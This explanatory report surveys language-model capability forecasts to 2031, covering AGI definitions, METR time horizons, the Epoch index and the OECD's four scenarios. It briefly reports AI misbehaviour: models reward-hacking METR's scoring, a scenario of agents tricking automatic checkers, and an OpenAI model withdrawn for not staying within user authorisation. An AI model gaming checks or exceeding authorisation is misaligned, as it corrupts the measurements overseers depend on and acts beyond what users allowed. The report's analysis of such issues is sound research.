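# Forecasts of Language-Model Capability to 2031: Scenarios and Disagreements

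## What is being forecast and where language models stood at the end of 2026

A forecast of language-model capability is a claim about what AI systems like ChatGPT and Claude will be able to do by a given date, usually three to five years ahead. AI companies, research groups, survey panels and governments make such forecasts, and at the end of 2026 their dates for similar-sounding events differed by decades. Some forecasters expected AI to take over AI research during 2027, while others expected steady gains whose effects would take a generation to spread. Much of that gap is real disagreement about the technology, but some of it arises because people use one term, most often "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), for quite different events, and because they treat high test scores, the ability to do useful work, and economic growth as the same thing.

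### How language models work and why they improved

A large language model is a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a short word or a piece of one). To write an answer, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

The network gets its general knowledge from pretraining. Developers start with random numbers and run the network over trillions of tokens of existing text, adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Predicting the next line of a proof or program takes some grasp of proofs and programs, so larger networks trained on more text with more computing power tend to become more capable generally. Most of the progress came from pretraining until about 2024.

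In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker scores the attempts (for example, by testing code or comparing answers), and training makes whatever led to success more likely. This works best where attempts are easy to check, which is probably a large part of why mathematics and coding moved fastest. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gave the rapid scaling-up of reinforcement learning as a plausible reason why benchmark scores began climbing faster in 2024. If so, he added, the pace should soon fall back, because companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on reinforcement learning once it takes up most of the training budget.

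Developers can also let a model use more computation on each answer, mainly by having it write out its reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, made this approach well known. Extra computation does not always help. In April 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines, tested o3, OpenAI's next such model. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025) reports that the high-compute version timed out or gave no response on most tasks.

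Finally, engineers give the model tools by wrapping it in a program, called a harness or scaffold, that lets it run commands, open web pages and edit files, then read the results and decide what to do next. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. The quality of the harness can change a score a great deal even when the model stays the same, which makes some of the most impressive results of 2026 harder to interpret.

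### Capability, usefulness and economic effect

Forecasters usually measure capability by performance on tests. Usefulness is whether a system does a job somebody wants done, at a low enough price and with little enough trouble to be worthwhile. Economic effect is the eventual change in output, wages and employment.

AI models have solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, as Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* recounts, but they are still a long way from producing empirical economics papers that a policymaker could rely on. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich runs a programme in which AI agents evaluate public policies from public data and write up the results. He and his colleague Olaf Willner ran an AI verifier over 1,000 of these papers. None was free of errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, which in some cases invalidated the headline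 result. A separate check of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals found a grave error in one in ten. The comparison is loose because the journal papers had already survived referees and a human reviewer looked over the serious errors in them.

Language models have so far brought some added costs to the economics profession. By one count, about a quarter of the working papers that economists filed with the National Bureau of Economic Research in July contained AI-assisted writing. The *Journal of Political Economy* will raise its submission fee to as much as $500 in 2027 to discourage slop. Neither fact shows that language models have made economics research better or cheaper.

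Language models can also be useful before they have any visible effect. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard took 134 human reviews of scholarly papers and had a Claude Opus model write a matching review for each. Three former journal editors compared ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI's review 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*. The sample is small, and the study has not yet been peer reviewed. Even if the result holds up, journals would still have to decide whether to drop their human referees, and until some of them do, the effect on how research is published will be close to nil.

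*Hurtling through 2026*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether an AI agent can organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests, which involves finding a date, sending invitations, tracking replies, and ordering food and a cake within budget. Agents seem able to do each step, but the author had not seen one do the whole task. One possible explanation is that they can, but only with more setup and spending on computation than a birthday party justifies, in which case the capability would exist without being useful for this task.

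Some forecasters treat these questions separately. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel separately about scores on a coding test, AGI, and AI's total impact on society, which panelists rated on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) treated the economy as a separate subject in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. People arguing in public often don't make these distinctions. Someone who expects AI to take over all coding in 2028 can sound opposed to someone who expects unremarkable GDP growth until 2031, even though they may not disagree.

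### The milestones and their definitions

"AGI" has never had a settled meaning. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has collected several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme has five levels, and at the lowest, "Emerging", a system only has to match unskilled people at non-physical tasks. ChatGPT and Gemini already counted as Emerging AGI under that scheme, so whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition.

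The AI Futures Project mostly gave up on the term "AGI" and forecasts narrower milestones. It first defined them through productivity in its model. By its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, it was using a plainer test for coding, asking whether a company would rather lose its software engineers or its AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) kept that test, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar one to researchers. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast the answers to questions with fixed rules, runs two long-standing AGI questions, each a list of tests.

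| Milestone | Set by | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI Futures Project | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's model: the AI alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, matches the output of all the human coders working without AI. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI Futures Project | A company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the AI than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. In the model: the AI is an AC and, on 1% of the company's computing power, chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers at the level of the company's best. |
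| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | Better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (the model accepts "at least as good"). In the model: with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs. It need not do them all at once, but must manage any 10% of them on half of the country's AI computing power. |
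| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | A commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus | One system that passes a text Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize; scores at least 90% on a hard test of resolving ambiguous pronouns; reaches the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data; and learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, exploring all 24 rooms, in under 100 hours of play. |
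| "General" AI | Metaculus | One system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio; can assemble a 1:8 scale model car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware; scores at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge; and solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. |

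The table uses the institute's definition from the body of the page. A footnote on the same page gives a different one: a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. "Top human" is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, "vast majority" is vaguer than 90% of tasks in every occupation, and the footnote sets no limit on cost. The institute asked panelists when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, not simply when it would exist.

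Two forecasters could agree on what a system will do and the month it will appear, yet report AGI dates ten years apart because they define AGI differently. Suppose that in 2027 an AI company has a system that designs and runs AI experiments better than the best scientists anywhere, and also does all the coding. This system is a SAR, but if the company keeps it in-house, it is not commercially available and so is not AGI by the institute's definition. It still would not meet that definition if the company sold it at eight times the cost of a human worker. It also fails Metaculus's "general" question, because it has never controlled a robot arm and cannot put a model car together. On a strict reading, it could even fail the "weakly general" question, because a model trained on the web has very likely seen more than ten SAT exams.

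Forecasters who define a system clearly may still be predicting the date of something other than its development. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, lists half a dozen things that people mean by "timelines", including the development of a system with some ability, its impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. He expects a SAR to lead quickly to a TED-AI, because a company could use the first to build the second. This is a prediction about how research works and doesn't follow from the definitions.

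### Two ways of measuring progress

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a skilled person, not by how long the model runs. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds about four times in five on test tasks that take a person three hours. The test tasks are mostly software tasks. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is to use the model for coding tasks much shorter than its horizon and hire a person for those much longer. In May 2026 METR estimated an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The same model's horizon is longer at 50%, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

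The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Old tests become too easy and new ones start out too hard, so no single test can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one. Epoch's statistical method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, relying on models that took overlapping sets of tests. The result works somewhat like a rating in chess: the units are arbitrary and only the differences carry information. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (undated) and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give this path for the leading score:

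| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch estimates that the leading score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Its later calculation gives 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the rate was about 16 points a year. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo thought the rate would probably fall back. By September 2026 it had not, but it had not clearly accelerated further either, at least among released models.

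Released models may be a poor guide to the pace of progress. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public scores are consistent with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise unchanged progress. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before. METR reached a similar figure from inside the company in November, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

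### Tests that ran out

Individual benchmarks moved much more abruptly than the index. When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reissued Tier 4 in June 2026 with 43 problems instead of 50. This makes the comparison slightly less exact, but corrections on this scale could hardly account for so large a rise.

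Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster and are harder to interpret. The benchmark consists of small game-like environments that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When it was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation recorded 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. On 3 September it recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness and 99.9% on another harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. Only the 62.7% can be compared directly with other models' scores, but the 99.9% may be a better guide to what a customer could get out of the model.

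Stories like these involve some selection, because people design new benchmarks around whatever current models fail at, so the first scores are bound to be near zero. ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor, began the same way, with o3 scoring 3% in April 2025 against an average of 60% for ordinary people. How long a test lasts after that is more informative, and these two lasted fourteen months and about six months.

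### The leading models

The main releases of late 2026 came within about a week of each other. On 9 November Anthropic launched two versions of one underlying model. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company claims that the model solved two open problems in black-hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all eligible users, while only authorised organisations can use Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of "commercially available" leaves open whether a system released on Mythos's terms would qualify.

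OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra, for the hardest projects, and GPT-6.2 Sol, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the model for everyday work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had scrapped the previous update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, puts the new Astra level with Fable on the ECI and three points behind Fable on the index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. He also lists two new Google models, Hydrogen and the larger Neon, and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max. Google had announced its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, at the end of September, with restricted access at first.

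According to OpenAI's safety assessment, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is the most relevant fact about this group for the AC and SAR milestones. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework set the "High" threshold at the equivalent of giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. An Automated Coder, by comparison, would have to be worth more to the company than all its engineers.

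## The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

On 3 February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a working paper to help governments plan for AI without relying on a single forecast. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030. The resulting AI systems range from ones much like those of 2025 to ones that surpass people at most things. The paper uses evidence up to October 2025, and its conclusions are not the OECD's official view.

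### The capability scale

The OECD describes each scenario using its AI Capability Indicators, which it released in a trial version in June 2025. The indicators are nine scales covering language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. (Metacognition is roughly the ability to monitor one's own reasoning and to know what one doesn't know.) Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers things computers have done for years, such as keyword search, and level 5 covers everything people can do with that ability. A system is rated at a level only if it shows most aspects of that level consistently and reliably.

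On the OECD's problem-solving scale, a level 2 system handles problems already stated in the technical terms of a field like engineering. A level 3 system can start from a description in everyday language, and a level 4 system can identify the problem in a messy social situation. On the memory scale, a level 3 system generalises from its training but does not learn in real time, while a level 4 system would learn gradually from experience. On the manipulation scale, a level 2 robot arm works in a controlled, fairly tidy space with no time pressure, and a level 3 system can cope with clutter and change.

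Experts working with the OECD rated the best systems of November 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* explains that the best system was not always a language model. The 2 for problem solving is based on older planning software that beats people at narrow jobs like logistics. The 3 for creativity is based on systems like the game-playing program AlphaZero, while language models typically get a 2 on that scale. The experts used their judgement where no formal test existed, which was often the case for creativity and social interaction. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* also says that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. A one-point difference between scenarios is therefore fairly imprecise.

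### Causes and capabilities

The table gives the OECD's hypothetical levels for 2030 on five of the nine scales. The last column gives the 50% time horizon on software tasks.

| | Language | Problem solving | Metacognition | Memory | Manipulation | Software time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 137 minutes |
| Progress stalls | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 hours |
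| Progress slows | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 days (48 hours) |
| Progress continues | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 24 days (576 hours) |
| Progress accelerates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | over a month (730 hours) |

In one scenario, progress stalls because current methods reach hard limits soon after 2025. Bigger models and more reasoning training might stop helping, or developers might run short of data, computing power or money. Nobody finds a new idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The OECD compares this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. AI products still spread and become easier to use, but their models continue to make up facts and lose track of long tasks. The OECD's main argument against this scenario is that five years without any useful new algorithm would be unlike the past.

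In the slower scenario, the same obstacles are weaker. Researchers have made most of the easy discoveries, as happened with antibiotics after the 1960s, and investors put in less as returns shrink. Models reason like researchers on well-structured problems and can do computer tasks that take a person hours or days, but they are still poor at learning new skills after release. Robots mostly stay in warehouses and laboratories.

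Progress continues if computing power and data keep growing, and algorithms keep improving, at about their past rates. Hobbs and colleagues think this is possible until around 2030, when electricity may become a constraint. In this scenario, models approximate learning on the job by combining notes, a very large working memory and regular automatic retraining. Robots can do some complex tasks outside factories, including some alongside people.

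In the OECD paper's scenario of accelerating progress, scaling continues alongside new breakthroughs, and AI contributes increasingly to its own development. AI reaches human level on every cognitive scale and learns continually, though robots still lag behind people unless built for a particular role. This would not meet the paper's definition of AGI, which requires level 5 on all nine scales, including the two for robots. It could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which leaves out physical work.

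These profiles assume that each ability keeps improving at roughly its current rate relative to the others. Because that may well not happen, each scenario also has two variants. In "Forgetful AI", for instance, progress continues in most respects, but memory stays at level 3, which keeps problem solving at level 3 too.

### One software project in four futures

Suppose a company wants to replace its billing software, a job that would take a skilled programmer a month, or about 170 hours.

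If progress has stalled, the programmer still runs the project. She divides it into forty or more pieces of up to four hours each, writes detailed instructions, supplies the background and checks the AI's work. The AI fails about half the time on four-hour tasks, so she would probably make the pieces much smaller.

If progress has slowed, she can hand the AI pieces of work that would take her a working week. She still has to define each piece clearly and review the important decisions. The AI does not learn the company's habits on the job, so she either explains them each time or has somebody train the model further on the company's material.

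If progress has continued, she can give the AI the whole project with a goal and some limits, and it plans the work, writes and tests the code, and asks the accounts department how it handles refunds. In the Forgetful AI variant, the AI can still work through many steps, but it is likely to fail if the project depends on learning and retaining what the accounts department said.

If progress has accelerated by 2030, an AI can choose its own projects. Given the broad goal of getting customers to pay on time, it might decide to replace the billing software, then drop that plan when the company's circumstances change.

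### Checking the numbers

The time horizons in the table come from METR's data. For software, the OECD starts from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. In the stalled scenario, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress continues, it doubles about eight times between late 2025 and mid-2030, reaching about 35,000 minutes (137 × 2⁸), or 24 days. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, so the horizon doubles only about four times in that period.

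In the accelerating scenario, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67 and so on. These times add up to no more than 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, however many doublings there are, so the formula gives an infinite time horizon in about August 2031. The authors avoid this by not extrapolating past a time horizon of one month, where they think the measure breaks down. They admit that the 10% is "relatively arbitrary". At 30% the scenario would arrive in 2027, at 3% in 2034, and without acceleration in 2037.

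The units are also misleading, because minutes are converted into 24-hour days rather than working days. A task of "24 days" is 576 hours of work, which is more than three months at 40 hours a week. The continuing scenario is therefore more impressive than it looks.

However, by the paper's estimate, time horizons at 80% success are five to ten times shorter than at 50%, or roughly 58 to 115 hours in the continuing scenario. Replacing the billing system takes 170 hours, so the AI would succeed more than 50% but less than 80% of the time, even though the scenario's written description has AI completing month-long projects with "high reliability".

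The starting point has a smaller inconsistency. It uses a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5, but the same annex elsewhere gives 217 minutes. The difference hardly matters, because using the higher figure would move every path forward by less than five months.

Events since October 2025 are a harder test of the scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues put GPT-5's 80% time horizon at 26 minutes, so a stall would have left it at about 52 minutes. By May 2026, METR's figure for Claude Mythos was over three hours, when even the accelerating scenario would have reached only about one hour. That figure and the open mathematical problems that models solved in 2026 make a plateau "soon after 2025" look wrong. However, one estimate on mostly software tasks does not show that the accelerating scenario is coming true, since that scenario also requires large gains in memory, social skills and robotics.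 A later plateau is still possible, and Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance quickly through 2027 and then stop.

### How the authors judged plausibility

The OECD reviewed the research literature, extrapolated trends and interviewed nine technical experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Eight of the nine worked at universities and the other at the UK's AI Security Institute, so none worked at a company building the largest models. A wider OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios. The OECD kept all four because the evidence was not strong enough to rule any of them out.

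The OECD deliberately gave no probabilities for the scenarios because it thought the future too uncertain. This reason is only partly convincing, since a wide spread of probabilities would have expressed that uncertainty. The experts thought the most likely abilities by 2030 were those in the scenarios where progress slows or continues. Only some of them thought it plausible that progress would halt, or accelerate to human level and beyond. Readers who see four scenarios without probabilities will probably give each about the same weight, although the experts did not consider them equally likely.

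### Other scenarios for the same period

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, by a large international group of scientists chaired by Bengio, gives much the same range for 2030, from a slowdown or plateau to dramatic acceleration. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and the two documents are better treated as one assessment, because they were not produced independently. The OECD paper acknowledges input from members of the safety report's writing team, and Bengio was one of the nine people interviewed for it. The OECD also notes on the page for *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* that the scenarios contributed to the safety report.

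The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, arranges its scenarios by how fast AI improves and also by how few organisations control the most advanced systems. The "Plateau" in CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* has similar causes to the OECD's stall, but its events are dated. By 2026 models are smarter but still make mistakes in basic reasoning, a shortage of data limits progress, and AI agents learn to trick the automatic checkers that grade them instead of mastering their tasks. US investment stalls and Europe builds on freely available models. By 2027 the most interesting work has moved to small, cheap models that run locally and suit particular languages and communities.

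CFG's scenario is easier to check than the OECD's, and its account of 2026 has not held up well. Models may still make silly mistakes, but they also solve open research problems, so progress has hardly stalled. The scenario's prediction about tricking checkers could still prove right even if the plateau does not come. The scenario also considers who gains if progress stops, which the OECD's capability levels leave out. With the same technical limits, Europe could do much better or much worse depending on its earlier investments.

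The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Scenarios in the same group differ in, for example, how widely people adopt AI, what happens to jobs and whether countries cooperate, so two countries with identical AI systems could be in different scenarios.

### What scenarios and probabilities are good for

The UK government's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes scenarios as a way to find a course of action that works under a range of conditions. Suppose a ministry is considering a rule that a named official must approve any benefit decision an AI makes. It can examine the rule under each scenario without estimating the scenario's probability. If AI progress stalls, the rule adds little work, because officials are checking everything anyway. If progress continues, the rule matters a great deal, because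 the AI could otherwise run the whole process. If AI comes to outclass the officials, the rule may become a formality, which the ministry would want to consider in advance.

Suppose a ministry is considering a retraining fund that costs €1 billion and would save €10 billion, but only if AI progress accelerates. The fund is worth having if the chance of acceleration is above 10%, so scenarios without probabilities cannot help the ministry decide. A forecast of "20% by 2030" could help, provided it describes the event that the fund's savings depend on. But the ministry could not tell from that number whether the AI could learn on the job or pick up a box, and so whether programmers or warehouse workers would need retraining first.

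Probability forecasts also make it possible to judge forecasters by their record. If one person gave acceleration a 5% chance and another gave it 60%, the outcome in 2030 will help show who forecasts better, especially if both have made many other forecasts. The OECD's set of scenarios is almost certain to include the actual outcome, because it ranges from no progress at all to superintelligence.

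## Extrapolating the length of tasks that models can complete

The OECD took its software time horizons from METR, as do most forecasters who extend a trend to predict when models will gain new abilities. When METR plots leading models' time horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, the points since 2019 lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives dates when models will be able to complete a month's work and, later, a year's work. The reliability of those dates depends on how METR measures the time horizons.

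### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, has clear instructions and produces a result that a program can score. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so if one person took an hour and another took four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

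Next, METR runs a model on every task several times and records how often it succeeds. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person seconds and mostly fail at those that take days. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rate against the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as much as going from 10 to 20 hours. The curve can be written as:

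P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which P is 0.8, equal to h ÷ 4^(1/β).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data file lists a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. These horizons imply that β is about 0.8. On the resulting curve, the model has a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task, 65% for an eight-hour task and 34% for a forty-hour task.

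On tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons fits this pattern. If a model had the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For recent models, the 80% horizon is only a tenth to a quarter of the 50% horizon, probably because there are some tasks of almost every length that they can't do.

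The task lengths also reflect how long a newcomer would take. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would often be much faster.

### The series and its doubling times

The table gives METR's estimates, with 95% confidence intervals for the 50% horizon. The first four rows come from the table that METR (2026) published in January. The other rows include METR's March correction to its curve-fitting, which lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, from about 14.5 hours to 12.

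| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32–106) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
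| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The models' ranking depends on the success rate used. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals overlap so much that neither difference is certain.

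To get a doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons. The result depends heavily on the starting year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted a possible acceleration from 2024. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days, or a little over six months, for the full period, but 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days counting from 2024. After the March correction, the estimate counting from 2023 was 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project looked at much the same data and settled on 4 and 4.5 months.

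The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. For the January version, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, removing some and rewriting others. These changes raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The new suite alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The 89-day figure also uses the shortest period of data and predates the March correction, so about four months is a safer estimate of the recent doubling time.

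### Extending the line

This extrapolation starts from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Getting from 16 hours to a working month takes log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4 doublings, and getting to a working year takes 7.0. Starting from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, it takes 5.8 doublings to reach a month and 9.3 to reach a year.

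| Doubling time | Work-month at 50% | Work-year at 50% | Work-month at 80% | Work-year at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| 4 months | spring 2027 | July 2028 | February 2028 | April 2029 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 | July 2029 | August 2031 |

A model that completes year-long software tasks half the time would arrive in late 2027, mid-2028 or spring 2030. Requiring 80% reliability would add seven to sixteen months.

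METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" because it regards longer measurements as unreliable on its suite, although the confidence interval also allows for a lower value. This uncertainty affects the forecast less than the choice of doubling time does. With a four-month doubling time, models would reach a work-year horizon at 50% success about seven months sooner if the true horizon was 55 hours, the top of the interval, and less than four months later if it was 8.5 hours. Choosing a doubling time of 89 days rather than seven months brings the same date forward by well over two years.

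A 2,000-hour task is harder to define. METR only counts a task as long if it can't be split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour problems therefore don't count as a long task, but debugging a complex system can, if each fix reveals a new fault. Much of a programmer's year is closer to the thousand separate problems, so a model could do a large share of that work well before it had a one-year horizon, at least if the rest of the job allowed it. But the job also includes talking to people and deciding what is worth building, which METR's tasks don't test. Forecasters still need some threshold. Kokotajlo, for instance, puts the horizon required for an Automated Coder at one year with 80% success.

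### Why the measurements became unreliable

To put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by 2026 it was running short of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and only five took 16 hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those 31 and used estimates for the other 26. The results at the top of the scale therefore depend on a few tasks of uncertain length. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to about 61. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

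Sparse data can also distort the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, and because a smooth S-curve cannot stay at 60% and then drop to zero, those failures lowered the estimate.

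Cheating is a bigger problem. Models sometimes get the scoring program to record a success without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the recorded successes illegitimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

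None of these scoring rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Leaving those runs out probably overstates it, since models may well cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. Counting them as successes measures something customers don't want. The choice of scoring rule alone accounts for the difference between 11 hours and 270, which is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

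Other critics object to what METR chose to measure. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls 50% success a low bar, points out that the chart covers only software, and adds that the suite can still measure progress at 80%. METR's estimates for Mythos Preview support this last claim, since the 80% estimate has a proportionally narrower interval (1.6 to 6.7 hours) than the 50% estimate. But METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, so the stricter standard mostly shifts the dates, as in the table above. Marcus would also like to see results at 95% or 99%, but METR says that measuring 99% would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result.

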